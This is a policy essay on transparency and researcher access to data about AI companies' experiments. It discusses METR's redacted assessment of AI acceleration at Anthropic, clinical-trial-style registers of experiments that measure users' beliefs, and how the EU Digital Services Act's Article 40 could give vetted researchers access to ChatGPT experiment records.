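METR's November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than it has under October's terms for embedded evaluators, which cover a separate project. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

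METR could still publish conclusions that differed from Anthropic's. In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

METR also pointed out that Anthropic's public and private reports differed. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that the public August report described AI as speeding up Anthropic's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic considered this estimate more likely too high than too low, but thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97,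 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic's public statement accurately summarized its central estimate but omitted how close that estimate was to the threshold. A provider could similarly report "no significant effect on beliefs" when its p-value was 0.06. An outside team with the private figures could reveal this only if its contract let it publish them.

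Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks METR worries about.

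Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, had set a higher standard in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She argues that outside scientists may have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but should be able to read the evidence and reach their own conclusions. Otherwise, she says, nobody can tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. She accepts that companies' intellectual property makes full transparency impossible.

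The trade-secret objection is strong in METR's case because the evidence was largely the secret itself, and an account of what makes AI research faster helps competitors speed up their own. The objection is weaker for belief studies, because a competitor learns little about how to build a chatbot from a finding that a warm tone moved opinions on nuclear power by half a point. Publishing early could reveal a planned feature, but a delay until launch would solve that. A more serious worry is that someone could use the finding to make a chatbot more persuasive. That could justify withholding a prompt written to manipulate people, as in DeepMind's experiments, but it would not justify hiding the effect of a default tone that millions of people already encounter.

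### What compulsory registration achieves in medicine

Even the best contract protects only researchers who have one. Medicine has gone further by making companies disclose trials they run themselves.

A US law of 2007 requires sponsors of most drug trials beyond the earliest stage to register them on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public government website, within 21 days of enrolling the first participant. The entry lists the treatments, the planned number of participants and the main outcome. Sponsors must then post summary results within a year of the last measurement of that outcome, although they can delay this while seeking approval for a new drug. In 2005, leading medical journals began refusing to publish trials that had not been registered in time.

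Registration lets outsiders know that a trial exists and what it was designed to measure, so they can notice if the result never appears or the main outcome changes. The results requirement puts the findings on record even if no journal accepts the paper.

Sponsors of clinical trials often miss the deadline for reporting results. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, examined 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had reported 41% on time and 64% in total. The law allowed fines of more than $10,000 a day, but the US government had not imposed any at the time. Goldacre, DeVito and colleagues (2018) found that sponsors had posted about half of the results due on the European Union's register. The rate was 68% for trials with a commercial sponsor and 11% for the rest.

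So companies complied better than universities, perhaps because drug makers employ staff to handle compliance and need regulators' goodwill for their next product. A chatbot provider doesn't need a regulator's approval to change its chatbot's tone, so enforcing a register of its experiments might depend more on fines.

A register is useful even when sponsors often break its rules. Researchers in the US study could count about 1,500 trials without reported results because the sponsors had registered them. Turner and colleagues, by contrast, needed the FDA's internal files to find unpublished antidepressant trials.

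The same information would help readers judge a provider's null result. In the earlier example, a provider ran three small studies and published one null result, and the reader's estimate of the probability that the tone shifts beliefs stayed at 50%. If a register showed that all three studies had null results, the estimate should fall to 40%. If it listed three studies but gave results for only one, readers would know to ask about the other two.

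### Minnesota's disclosure law

Minnesota has applied a similar idea to social media platforms. Its Prohibiting Social Media Manipulation Act, passed in 2024, requires them to disclose how their products work, including details of product experiments on 1,000 or more users. Platforms must describe the conditions they tested and report results on how users viewed or engaged with certain kinds of content. These requirements took effect in July 2025.

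This is closer to a results register than to a trial register, because a platform doesn't have to announce an experiment before it starts. Outsiders therefore can't compare the published outcomes with an earlier plan. The results a platform must disclose concern what people look at and interact with, so it could comply in full without reporting what its users believed.

The law probably doesn't apply to ordinary chatbots. It covers services on which account holders create, share and view user-generated content, largely for social interaction. Someone asking ChatGPT about nuclear power is talking to software, and other users don't normally see the exchange. Whether the law applies is less clear when a social media company builds a chatbot into its platform. Minnesota could plausibly treat an experiment on a chatbot inside Instagram as one of the platform's product experiments, but legislators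 wrote the law with feeds and recommendations in mind.

It is also uncertain whether the law is constitutional. The First Amendment limits when a US government can force companies to speak. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that parts of a California law probably violated the amendment by requiring platforms to report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. That court's rulings don't bind courts in Minnesota, and a bare description of an experiment may be easier to defend than an account of a company's views on hate speech. But a company could argue that a duty to report results on "low-quality" content forces it to make contested judgements. A belief register would be legally safer if companies reported sample sizes, question wording and averages, and left the interpretation to others.

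### A register limited to experiments on beliefs

A large provider may run thousands of experiments a year, many on trivial matters such as the colour of a button. Registering them all need not take much work, since experiment software already logs most of the details. But it would make important experiments, such as one on a chatbot's tone, hard to find.

One solution is to register only experiments that measure users' beliefs as an outcome. This should include any experiment that asks users what they think is true or what they favour, or that uses a classifier to infer these views from their conversations. It should not matter how the company labels its survey. For example, a question about whether nuclear power is safe measures a belief even if the company files it under "user satisfaction".

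A user threshold would reduce the burden further, but providers could get around it. The tone experiment needs 78,400 answers, and a provider could collect them in 79 studies of fewer than 1,000 people each, then pool the results privately. The rule should therefore add up the users across all tests of the same change.

The most serious objection is that companies may avoid research if they have to publish the results. METR has raised a similar concern that duties to disclose AI risks could encourage developers to avoid discovering them, according to a machine-written summary on PulseAugur. Meta staff have already alleged that lawyers discouraged sensitive research there. A provider under a belief register could run the same tone experiment, measure only thumbs up and thumbs down, and have nothing to register. OpenAI's tests of the flattering GPT‑4o update would have escaped registration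 this way.

Medicine largely avoids this problem because a drug maker can't sell a new drug without testing it. Nobody has to test a chatbot's effect on beliefs before releasing it, so the register would need a different rule for which tests to include. It could cover any large randomised test of a change likely to influence beliefs, such as a new tone, a memory feature or a new way of handling political questions, regardless of what the provider measures. This rule is vaguer than one based on whether a test measures beliefs, and companies would dispute it, but a published list of the kinds of change that count would settle most cases.

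Under this version, a provider could still avoid measuring beliefs, but others would know that two randomly assigned groups existed. Approved researchers who learned of the experiment in time could ask to survey the users themselves. An immediate public announcement could spoil the experiment, because users might guess which tone they had been assigned. A provider could instead file its entries in stages with an independent archive.

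| When | What the provider files | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the experiment starts | Versions compared, planned number of users, any outcomes and planned end date | The archive and approved researchers |
| When it ends or the provider stops it | Actual dates, users in each group and the reason for any early stop | Everyone, along with the original entry |
| Within a year | Results for every outcome listed, including null results | Everyone |

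Under the requirement to explain an early stop, Meta would have had to put its reasons for ending Project Mercury on record in 2020, five years before the court filings.

A register can't give researchers the data. A researcher who learns from the register that 784,000 users per group are getting the chatbot's old or new tone still needs the provider to share the assignment record and send those users a survey, either voluntarily or because a law requires it.

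## What Article 40 of the EU Digital Services Act lets researchers request

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), Regulation (EU) 2022/2065, can require some providers to share records like these with outside researchers. It covers very large online platforms (VLOPs) and very large online search engines (VLOSEs), which have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU and have been designated by the European Commission. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a VLOSE on 31 August 2026. Researchers may therefore be able to obtain the assignment record of a ChatGPT experiment and any survey answers OpenAI collected, but they can't use Article 40 to make OpenAI start asking users what they believe.

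### Public data and private data

Prighter's *Data access and scrutiny* reproduces the wording of Article 40, which gives researchers two ways to request data. The one in paragraph 12 covers data already publicly accessible in a service's online interface. Researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and request only the data they need. They don't have to work for a university, and staff of non-profit organisations also qualify. They apply directly to the company, which must give them access without undue delay.

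On a social network, this route covers public posts and the number of people who liked them. A chatbot has much less public data, because it usually shows each reply to one person. A researcher might argue that any reply the public can get by typing a question is publicly accessible, and rely on paragraph 12 to send ChatGPT the same test questions every day. Paragraph 12 doesn't settle whether that is right. Either way, users' survey answers and the experimental groups they were assigned to aren't public, so the tone experiment needs the other route.

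Paragraph 4 covers non-public data, which only vetted researchers can request. A national regulator approves them for one specific project, which must help people detect and understand "systemic risks" in the EU or assess what companies do to reduce them. These risks include illegal content and negative effects on fundamental rights, civic discourse, elections, public health, minors and mental well-being, according to the *FAQs* (2025) of the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, a research centre inside the Commission.

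Many beliefs relate to something on that list. A study of how a chatbot changes opinions on vaccines concerns public health, and one on immigration concerns civic discourse. Researchers would find it harder to justify a study of whether flattery makes people overrate their own business ideas, although that is also an effect on beliefs.

### From application to access

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/* (2025) sets out the procedure for requesting private data. The European Commission adopted it in July 2025, and it came into force on 29 October. Each company must first publish a catalogue that describes the data researchers can request and suggests how to provide them. The catalogue need not be complete, but researchers may also request data it leaves out, so a company cannot keep an embarrassing experiment from them just by not listing it.

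Researchers apply through an online portal to a national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator, either in their own country or in the country where the company has its EU base. OpenAI's EU base is in Ireland, so the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, makes the final decision on every application for ChatGPT data.

Applicants must belong to a research organisation, such as a university, disclose who is funding the project, and declare that they have no commercial interests relevant to it. Some of the academics in the 2020 election study had received grants or consulting fees from Meta, and under Article 40 they would have had to show that these ties didn't disqualify them. Applicants must also explain why they need the data, how long they need it, and how they will protect the data.

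Researchers must also commit to making their results publicly available free of charge. Article 40 gives the company no right to approve the findings, which puts researchers in a better position than most contracts between AI companies and evaluators do. The regulator can still make a non-disclosure agreement a condition of access, so researchers have reason to check that it doesn't cover their results. The company also can't end access early because it dislikes a finding. Only the regulator can withdraw a researcher's approval, after finding that the researcher no longer meets the conditions and hearing their side.

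The regulator has 80 working days to decide. If it approves the project, it sends the company a reasoned request, which is a formal order to provide specific data by a set date. The request also sets the conditions of access, which for sensitive data may include a secure processing environment, a controlled computer system where researchers can analyse the data but not take it out. The regulator then publishes an overview of the request, including the topic, the company and the type of data requested.

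The company can ask the regulator to amend the request only if it doesn't have access to the data, or if sharing them would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, particularly trade secrets. When it asks for an amendment, it must propose an alternative, such as different data or another means of access. According to the delegated regulation's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before its articles), commercial considerations can justify stricter conditions but not an automatic refusal.

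If the company dislikes the regulator's answer, it can ask for mediation at its own expense. The regulator can decline to take part, and its decision stands if mediation fails. The company can also go to court at any point, which could take much longer.

| Stage | Time limit | Total since application |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator decides on the application | 80 working days | 16 weeks |
| Company asks for an amendment | 15 days | About 18 weeks |
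| Regulator decides on the amendment | 15 days | About 20 weeks |
| Company asks for mediation | 5 working days | About 21 weeks |
| Mediation begins | 20 working days | About 25 weeks |
| Mediation ends | 40 working days | About 33 weeks |

These totals don't account for public holidays or the time the company is then given to deliver the data. The regulator can also take more than 80 working days to make the first decision if it gives reasons and a new date.

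The company must provide the data with whatever researchers need to understand them, such as codebooks and changelogs. In a chatbot experiment, a changelog could show whether an update changed the holdout group's chatbot during the experiment. The company can't stop researchers from using standard analysis software unless the reasoned request includes that restriction.

### The results of A/B tests

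Recital 13 of the delegated regulation gives examples of data that researchers can request, including users' profile information, records of what each person saw and did, and data on how a service recommends content. The examples also include data on testing new features "prior to their deployment", including "the results of A/B tests".

If OpenAI tried a warm tone on a few users before deciding whether to launch it, the experiment would match this example. The tone experiment is a less clear match, because its holdout group keeps the old tone after almost everyone else has received the new one. OpenAI could argue that the drafters deliberately limited the example to tests before launch. It could also read "results" narrowly and offer a summary table instead of user-level data. That would limit researchers to a level 1 check, because level 2 requires user-level data.

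The researcher has the better argument on both points. Recital 13 describes its list as "current examples" and states that the kinds of data are expected to change over time. The binding rules are in the articles, which don't limit requests to particular types of data but require the data to be necessary and proportionate for research on a systemic risk. The example also covers data "related to" testing, which includes assignment records as well as results. Even without the example, the records of what each user saw would show which tone they received.

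Some holdouts also qualify as evidence about risk reduction, even if a court reads the wording about tests before launch narrowly. Suppose OpenAI told the Commission that it had made ChatGPT less flattering to protect users' mental well-being. A random group still using the old version would be the best available evidence of whether the change worked. Article 40 grants access for two purposes, one of which is assessing such measures.

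Article 40 doesn't set an earliest date for the data. It covers data that a company has now and that help explain a current risk. A researcher could therefore ask for the A/B tests of the flattering GPT‑4o update from April 2025, if OpenAI still had them, even if OpenAI objected that ChatGPT wasn't a designated service then.

### When ChatGPT's obligations begin

The European Commission's notice, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, gives companies four months from notification to comply, "i.e. by January 2027". The deadline given for OpenAI varied between news reports. MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU’s DSA* (2026), published on the morning of the announcement, gave the end of November, while PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) gave the end of December.

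Under the legal rule reproduced in legalblog.ie's *Large Platforms & Engines*, the obligations apply four months after the Commission notifies the company. The Commission hasn't announced exactly when it notified OpenAI. If it did so on 31 August, the obligations begin on 31 December 2026. If the notification arrived a few days later, they begin in early January. November is too early in either case, and January 2027 is the safest date for researchers to plan around.

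The Commission may have corrected its notice after publishing it. PPC Land describes a version that listed the Irish regulator as Reddit's supervisor, but the current version lists the Dutch one. An earlier draft might also explain the November date.

OpenAI was already subject to the DSA's general rules for search engines. The designation added the stricter ones, including Article 40. It was based on OpenAI's published user numbers, which have grown quickly. In October 2025, OpenAI reported an average of 120.4 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search feature in the EU, according to Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026). The figure used for the designation was 159.1 million, for the six months to March 2026. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives an average of about 185.6 million for the six months to September.

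### Search or the whole chatbot?

These figures count only people who used ChatGPT's web search feature. Many conversations don't use it. For example, someone who asks for arguments about nuclear power may get an answer the model wrote from its training alone. Whether Article 40 covers data about that conversation depends on how much of ChatGPT the Commission has designated.

The European Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it responds to questions "including by searching the web". The Commission's public list of designated services names ChatGPT without limiting the designation to search. The full decision might explain which parts of ChatGPT are covered, but it was still unavailable when the Commission updated the list on 6 November 2026.

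The DSA requires a company to assess risks from its designated service and from "related systems". In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) see a case for a broad interpretation that treats the chat function as one of those systems, though they don't regard the question as settled. Both work at AWO, a Brussels agency that advises on technology policy, and had argued since 2023 for treating ChatGPT as a very large search engine.

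How ChatGPT works supports their argument. The same model can write replies with and without a web search, and a warm default tone would affect both. OpenAI can hardly explain the risks of its search answers without describing the model and instructions that produce them. The Commission has also claimed the power to investigate "any related system" of the newly designated services.

OpenAI could answer that the designation rests entirely on search users. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that Snapchat was designated for its social networking, not its messaging service. PPC Land reports that the Commission designated WhatsApp because of Channels, a feature for broadcasting to the public. These examples suggest that an app can have one heavily regulated feature among many others, although they concern platforms and private messages between people. *Between Search and Platform* (2026) also points out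 that the DSA defines online platforms as a type of hosting service but doesn't say which of its basic categories search engines belong to.

A narrow interpretation would shrink the dataset and could also bias the experiment. Suppose half of users support nuclear power, with an average answer of 74, and half are sceptics, with an average of 34. In the holdout, half of each group uses search during the study, so the average among searchers is 54, the same as among all users. Suppose also that the warm tone changes nobody's opinion but makes sceptics slightly less likely to look things up, so only 47.5% of them use search. The average among searchers in the warm group would then be 54.5.

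A researcher who received only the searchers' records would find a half-point effect that doesn't exist. Random assignment made the full groups comparable, but the tone affected who searched, and therefore who ended up in the dataset. The researcher needs records for everyone in the experiment, whether or not they searched. This is a scientific reason to include ordinary chats even if the research question concerns only the search feature.

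OpenAI couldn't easily raise this dispute in an amendment request, because being outside the law's scope isn't one of the two permitted grounds. It would have to persuade the regulator before the reasoned request was issued, or challenge the request in court.

### Chatbots that Article 40 doesn't cover

The Commission's list contains only three search engines: Google Search, Microsoft's Bing and ChatGPT. Claude isn't on it in any form, and neither is the standalone Gemini app. A researcher therefore can't use Article 40 to request Anthropic's records on Claude, even for a project on elections or public health.

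These chatbots can also search the web, so the Commission's reasoning about ChatGPT could apply to them. But Article 40 covers a service only after the Commission designates it, which requires at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI reported nearly three times that many users ten months before the Commission designated ChatGPT. In February 2026, Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a ‘Very Large Online Platform’* reported that the Commission hoped to finish by the end of March, but it took until the end of August.

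Some AI features fall under the law because they belong to a service that the Commission has designated. The Commission is investigating Grok, the chatbot built into X, as part of its supervision of X. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the non-profit AlgorithmWatch is using vetted access to study AI Overviews, the summaries that appear in Google Search. So a researcher could ask Google for tests of those summaries but might get nothing on the Gemini app, even if both ran on the same model. The researcher would first have to show that the app was a related system of Google Search.

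This makes it hard to compare companies. If ChatGPT were found to shift beliefs by half a point, researchers couldn't use Article 40 to check whether Claude did the same.

### An application for the tone experiment

Suppose OpenAI has given ChatGPT a warmer tone, kept a holdout group on the old one, and surveyed both groups about nuclear power. A political scientist at a Danish university wants to study the experiment's effects on civic discourse. She requests each user's group, date of first exposure and any survey answers, along with the exact questions and the log of changes to both versions. This data is enough for a level 2 check, and leaving out conversations makes the request easier to defend as proportionate.

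Her application might never get that far, because OpenAI doesn't have to announce its experiments. If the catalogue didn't mention this one, she could ask for all randomised tests of ChatGPT's tone since a given date, but the regulator might find such a broad request unnecessary or too vague. Under a separate paragraph of Article 40, the regulator can make OpenAI explain how it tests its algorithms. But the regulator can use the answers only to check whether the company is complying with the DSA, so it couldn't pass her a list of experiments. A public register of experiments would solve this problem.

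She would then have to connect the experiment to civic discourse. The bell-curve estimate used earlier implies that a half-point shift would move about 0.8% of people across the midpoint of the scale. That is about 1.5 million of the 185.6 million users, which supports calling the risk systemic. But the law covers negative effects, and it isn't obvious that slightly more favorable views of nuclear power harm public debate. She would do better to ask whether an agreeable chatbot makes supporters and opponents more certain and pushes their views further apart. She doesn't need to prove this beforehand, since the research is meant to test it.

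The regulator would also ask why she couldn't get the data elsewhere, for example by recruiting volunteers. She would answer that only OpenAI has records of enough ordinary users to detect an effect of half a point.

Article 40 concerns risks in the EU, so OpenAI might argue that the researcher needs only European users' records. If a sixth of the 78,400 answers came from the EU, she would have about 6,500 per group, and her chance of detecting a real half-point effect would fall from 80% to about 21%. She could argue that answers from elsewhere help her estimate the effect on Europeans. Nothing in Article 40 expressly excludes those answers, but the regulator would have to find them necessary.

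Privacy law complicates the application but doesn't rule it out. Answers about politics can reveal political opinions, which EU law treats as especially sensitive. The researcher would need a legal basis for using these answers and would probably have to assess the risks to the people who gave them. OpenAI couldn't refuse merely by citing data protection, because the delegated regulation states that Article 40 gives companies a legal basis for providing personal data, including sensitive data, to vetted researchers.

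OpenAI's most promising objection would be that the system prompt behind the warm tone is a trade secret. The regulator would have to consider whether OpenAI had backed up this claim, how likely and serious the harm from disclosure would be, and whether a secure environment would prevent it. If OpenAI offered sample replies from each version instead, the researcher could probably accept them.

If OpenAI objected and asked for mediation, the researcher might wait 33 weeks for a final decision, and a holdout of three to six months would have ended by then. She could still recompute OpenAI's result if the company had kept the records. But neither Article 40 nor the delegated regulation expressly requires a company to preserve data while a researcher's application is pending. The Commission has ordered TikTok and X to retain data for its own investigations, but a researcher can't order a company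 to retain data.

If the experiment were still running, the published overview of her request could spoil it by revealing to users and OpenAI's product teams what she was studying. To avoid this, she could describe the topic in general terms and leave the survey questions out of the overview.

### If OpenAI never asked the question

The application is much weaker if OpenAI recorded only thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI could then say it doesn't have the belief data, which is the first permitted ground for an amendment. The delegated regulation mentions nonexistent data as a possible justification. OpenAI might offer the ratings instead, but an alternative has to suit the purpose of the request, and the ratings don't show what users believe.

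She could still measure beliefs herself. While the holdout was running, she could recruit ChatGPT users, survey them about nuclear power and ask permission to find out which tone they had been assigned. She could then request only their assignment records. The delegated regulation's recitals cover cases in which researchers combine a company's data with data from elsewhere. Because she could run the survey before the records arrived, even a 33-week procedure wouldn't necessarily stop her. This would be a level 3 check, although she would need a safe way to match the survey answers to the assignment records.

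Her main problem would be the size of the holdout. If it contained 1% of users, a random panel of 20,000 users would include only about 200 people from the holdout. With a standard deviation of 25 points, she would have 80% power to detect a difference of about five points. To detect half a point, she would need a panel of roughly two million. OpenAI could invite everyone in the holdout directly, but Article 40 does not require it to send surveys for researchers.

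### Could the DSA require an experiment?

As worded, Article 40 doesn't give researchers the power to demand a new experiment. It requires companies to "provide access to data", and the delegated regulation describes these as data that companies hold. Withholding a chatbot's new tone from a random group of users, or surveying users, would create data that don't yet exist. The regulator's power to demand an explanation of testing likewise applies to tests the company has already done.

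Other parts of the DSA come closer. A designated company must assess its systemic risks every year and before it launches a feature that is likely to have a critical impact on those risks. A new default tone for ChatGPT might be such a feature. A recital that the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces says companies should test their assumptions with the groups most affected, using methods that include surveys "as appropriate". But the recital is mainly about consulting those groups. It doesn't call for a randomised comparison of what users believe, and a company could follow it by holding a few focus groups.

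The DSA also requires companies to reduce the risks they find. Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* reproduces a list of possible measures, including "testing and adapting their algorithmic systems". OpenAI could do this by running a holdout with a belief survey, or it could choose another measure on the list.

Companies' published risk assessments suggest that few would run such a demanding test unless asked. The Knight-Georgetown Institute found that the first set, published in late 2024, lacked specific information about the data, metrics and methods behind them. *From First to Second Iteration*, by the European civil-society groups Liberties and EPD, found no substantial change in how companies treated risks to civic discourse and elections in the second set a year later. These reports predate ChatGPT's designation, so OpenAI's first assessment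 could be better.

The Commission might be able to obtain an experiment that a researcher can't. It has accepted legally binding commitments from AliExpress and TikTok in DSA cases. If it opened a case against OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on civic discourse, OpenAI could offer to run a holdout, survey the users and share the results. Outside evidence could help start such a case. Liesenfeld explains in *The Legal Significance of Independent Research based on Article 40 DSA* that lawmakers hoped researchers' access would produce evidence about threats to society and democracy. But the Commission would have to decide that the evidence justified a case, and OpenAI would probably have to agree to the experiment.

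## How mandated access has worked so far, in the EU and elsewhere

By mid-September 2026, almost eleven months after researchers could first apply for private data under Article 40, regulators had approved no applications. Bruns (2026) reported this in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, in his notes on a conference talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute. The separate, older right to public data has led to a fine and a court order. It doesn't cover the tone experiment's assignment record or survey answers, but its history gives some idea of what happens when a company resists.

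### Public data

The DSA has required companies to share public data with qualifying researchers since 2023. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, in its first decision that a company had broken the law. One of the three breaches was making it too hard for researchers to get public data. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) reports that X had accepted only 4.7% of researchers' requests. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) explains that the access X did offer was equivalent to a commercial plan that anyone could buy for $5,000 a month or more.

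*Digital Services Act* (2026), an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org, reports that the Commission's decision also treats taking more than two months to handle a request as an undue delay. Researchers don't have to prove that the data would be useful only for studying systemic risks. They can also scrape (automatically collect) public content without asking the company first. This would help a team that sends ChatGPT test questions every day, if ChatGPT's replies count as public data.

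Researchers can also go to court. On 17 February 2026, a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit that wanted to study risks around Hungary's elections, access to public data without volume limits until 30 June. The group had lost an earlier case about German elections because the court thought it had waited too long to sue. Alvarado Rincón and colleagues write that German courts usually expect an urgent claim within a month or two of the problem coming to light. An urgent order could arrive before a holdout of three to six months ended, but this route covers only public data.

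X also had to change its practices. In mid-July 2026, the Commission accepted a revised plan from X after rejecting its first set of proposals. X promised to stop prohibiting eligible researchers from scraping, to process applications faster and to provide free access through its API, an interface that lets software fetch data automatically. The Brussels Times reports that the Board for Digital Services, made up of national regulators, had found X's proposed changes only partially adequate and the overall plan insufficient. The Commission says it clarified several points in response. X has six months to carry out the plan, after which an outside auditor will check it.

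Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers*, welcomes the plan but doubts it will last. The Commission has disclosed too little to show how the new screening will work. X promises not to exclude eligible researchers "in error", which implies that its earlier refusals were honest mistakes. X may have made its promises mainly to avoid daily penalties, and its legal challenge to the decision could still weaken the duties researchers rely on.

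*DSA40 Data Access Tracker*, by Klinger, Ohme and Seiling, describes a tracker where researchers can report the outcomes of their data requests. It belongs to the DSA 40 Data Access Collaboratory, a joint project of the Weizenbaum Institute and the European New School. According to Samuel, none of the tracked applications to X had led to direct access. That is compatible with the Commission's 4.7% acceptance rate for X. If X accepted requests at random at that rate, there would be about a 38% chance of no acceptances in a batch of 20. The tracker also relies on voluntary reports, and researchers with a grievance may be more likely to report than those who got their data.

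TikTok did much better by this measure, approving about three quarters of the applications it received. But approval doesn't guarantee usable data. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don’t succeed*, call TikTok's research interface "mysteriously incomplete and buggy". In October 2025, the Commission reached the preliminary view that both TikTok and Meta had broken the rules on public data, with burdensome procedures that often left researchers with partial or unreliable data. A company can contest such a view or offer changes before the Commission decides. In a May 2026 summary of its enforcement, the only fine the Commission mentioned was the one against X (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026).

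The Commission sent X its preliminary findings in July 2024, and X's deadline for fixing its practices falls two and a half years later. If OpenAI obstructed researchers as soon as its obligations began in January 2027, and the Commission objected that same day, OpenAI's deadline at the same pace would be in mid-2029, long after any holdout now running had ended.

### Applications for private data

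Researchers could apply for private data starting on 28 October 2025. By 19 May 2026, regulators across the EU had received 49 applications and were assessing them. Most were for data from social media platforms, and some of the applicants wanted to study AI features.

On 19 February 2026, the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, rejected one of the first applications for failing five of the seven conditions. The applicants, Goanta, Iamnitchi and a third researcher, were two computer scientists and a legal scholar from two Dutch universities. They wanted to study paid political content on TikTok after Romania's 2024 presidential election, and had applied through the Dutch regulator on the day the portal opened. Two of the three had taken part in a European Research Council pilot on how Article 40 would work.

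Part of the problem was paperwork. The team couldn't prove that its members belonged to a research organisation, because its documents were in a language the regulator doesn't accept. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* specifies English or Irish. The team also hadn't said enough about its independence from commercial interests, its data security or how it would publish results without exposing personal data. It hadn't adequately justified the data and time periods it asked for.

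Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame. They had prepared the application like a grant proposal, and concluded that it was a legal filing that a university's lawyers, security staff and data protection officer should help write. They had also applied before Coimisiún na Meán published guidance on its criteria, process and data protection expectations. MLex's *Irish regulator clarifies application process for DSA researcher data access* (2026) reported the guidance on 20 February, the day after the refusal.

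The Danish political scientist who wants the tone experiment's records could avoid most of these mistakes by following the guidance and translating her documents. Justifying her request would be harder, because she would have to explain why she needs particular columns of an assignment record she has never seen, from an experiment whose dates she may not know.

Ireland, where most of the largest services are based, had not yet issued a formal order to any company either. The law firm Matheson (2026), writing some time after the February guidance, expected the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, to issue its first such order, called a reasoned request, before long. The regulator had reportedly rejected one application, probably Goanta and Iamnitchi's. Matheson adds that a company that thinks a researcher is entitled to no data at all may have to challenge the request under Irish broadcasting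 law, within a tight deadline. Any dispute over whether ChatGPT's designation extends beyond search would probably take this route.

In a September talk, Weller attributed the delay to regulators putting several rounds of questions to applicants before they would consider approval. An application from the first week that was still open when she spoke had been pending for 46 weeks, while the full official procedure takes about 33. The claim that nobody had won approval is second-hand, from notes taken during the talk. But regulators must publish an overview of every reasoned request, so people who follow the subject as closely as Weller would probably notice an approval.

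AlgorithmWatch, the non-profit studying Google's AI Overviews, therefore can't have received Google's private data under Article 40 by then, even though Vermeulen and Lemoine describe it as using vetted access. AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* says only that the group applied, through the German regulator, in the week the rules took effect. The headline of its press release, which describes an investigation "using brand new data access rules", may have caused the confusion. In the text, AlgorithmWatch says it is requesting data on how many people still visit websites after a search and how many stop at the AI summary.

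AlgorithmWatch had tried once before, on 17 February 2024, when it requested data about the use of chatbots ahead of that year's European Parliament elections. The rules it needed took effect 20 months later, long after the elections.

### What counts as "data"

Even if a regulator approves a request, the company may argue about what it has to hand over. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, points out that neither the DSA nor the delegated regulation defines "data". A floating signifier, a term from the political theorist Ernesto Laclau, is a word with no settled meaning, which rival groups try to define in their own favour. Annabell argues that companies take advantage of the missing definition by treating data as aggregated, anonymised, numerical and predefined datasets.

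The evidence comes from the legal texts, the data catalogues that companies began publishing in November 2025, and ten responses to a late-2024 consultation on the draft rules. The responses covered 15 of the 25 services designated at the time. Booking.com and Amazon argued that "data" should mean only raw quantitative datasets, while X objected to sharing raw data. Meta said companies shouldn't have to create new data, such as by building tools to log something they don't already record.

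Each of the restrictions that Annabell describes would damage a request for the tone experiment's records in a different way.

| If "data" means only | The researcher would get | What she could check |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregated data | The average answer and number of users in each group | Level 1 only |
| Anonymised data | Each user's group and answer, with no identifiers | Level 2, but she couldn't match users to a survey of her own for level 3 |
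| Numerical data | Groups, dates and answers, without the question wording or the log of changes | The arithmetic, but not what the numbers measured |
| Predefined datasets | Whatever the company has already packaged | Nothing, if the experiment isn't included |

The delegated regulation's rules on catalogues and documentation offer some protection against limiting access to numerical data or predefined datasets. According to Bruns, researchers had also asked for A/B test data, which the recitals now mention. The definition Booking.com and Amazon wanted would even help her in one respect, because an assignment record is a raw quantitative dataset.

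Aggregation is the bigger danger because a company can justify releasing only summary tables on privacy grounds, even though a secure processing environment would also protect privacy.

Meta's objection is consistent with Article 40, which covers only existing data. But it would go too far if a company used it to avoid joining two tables it already has. Matching a table of assignments to a table of survey answers by user identifier, for example, only rearranges existing records. Almost any export requires some work like this, so exempting companies from it would leave researchers with very little data.

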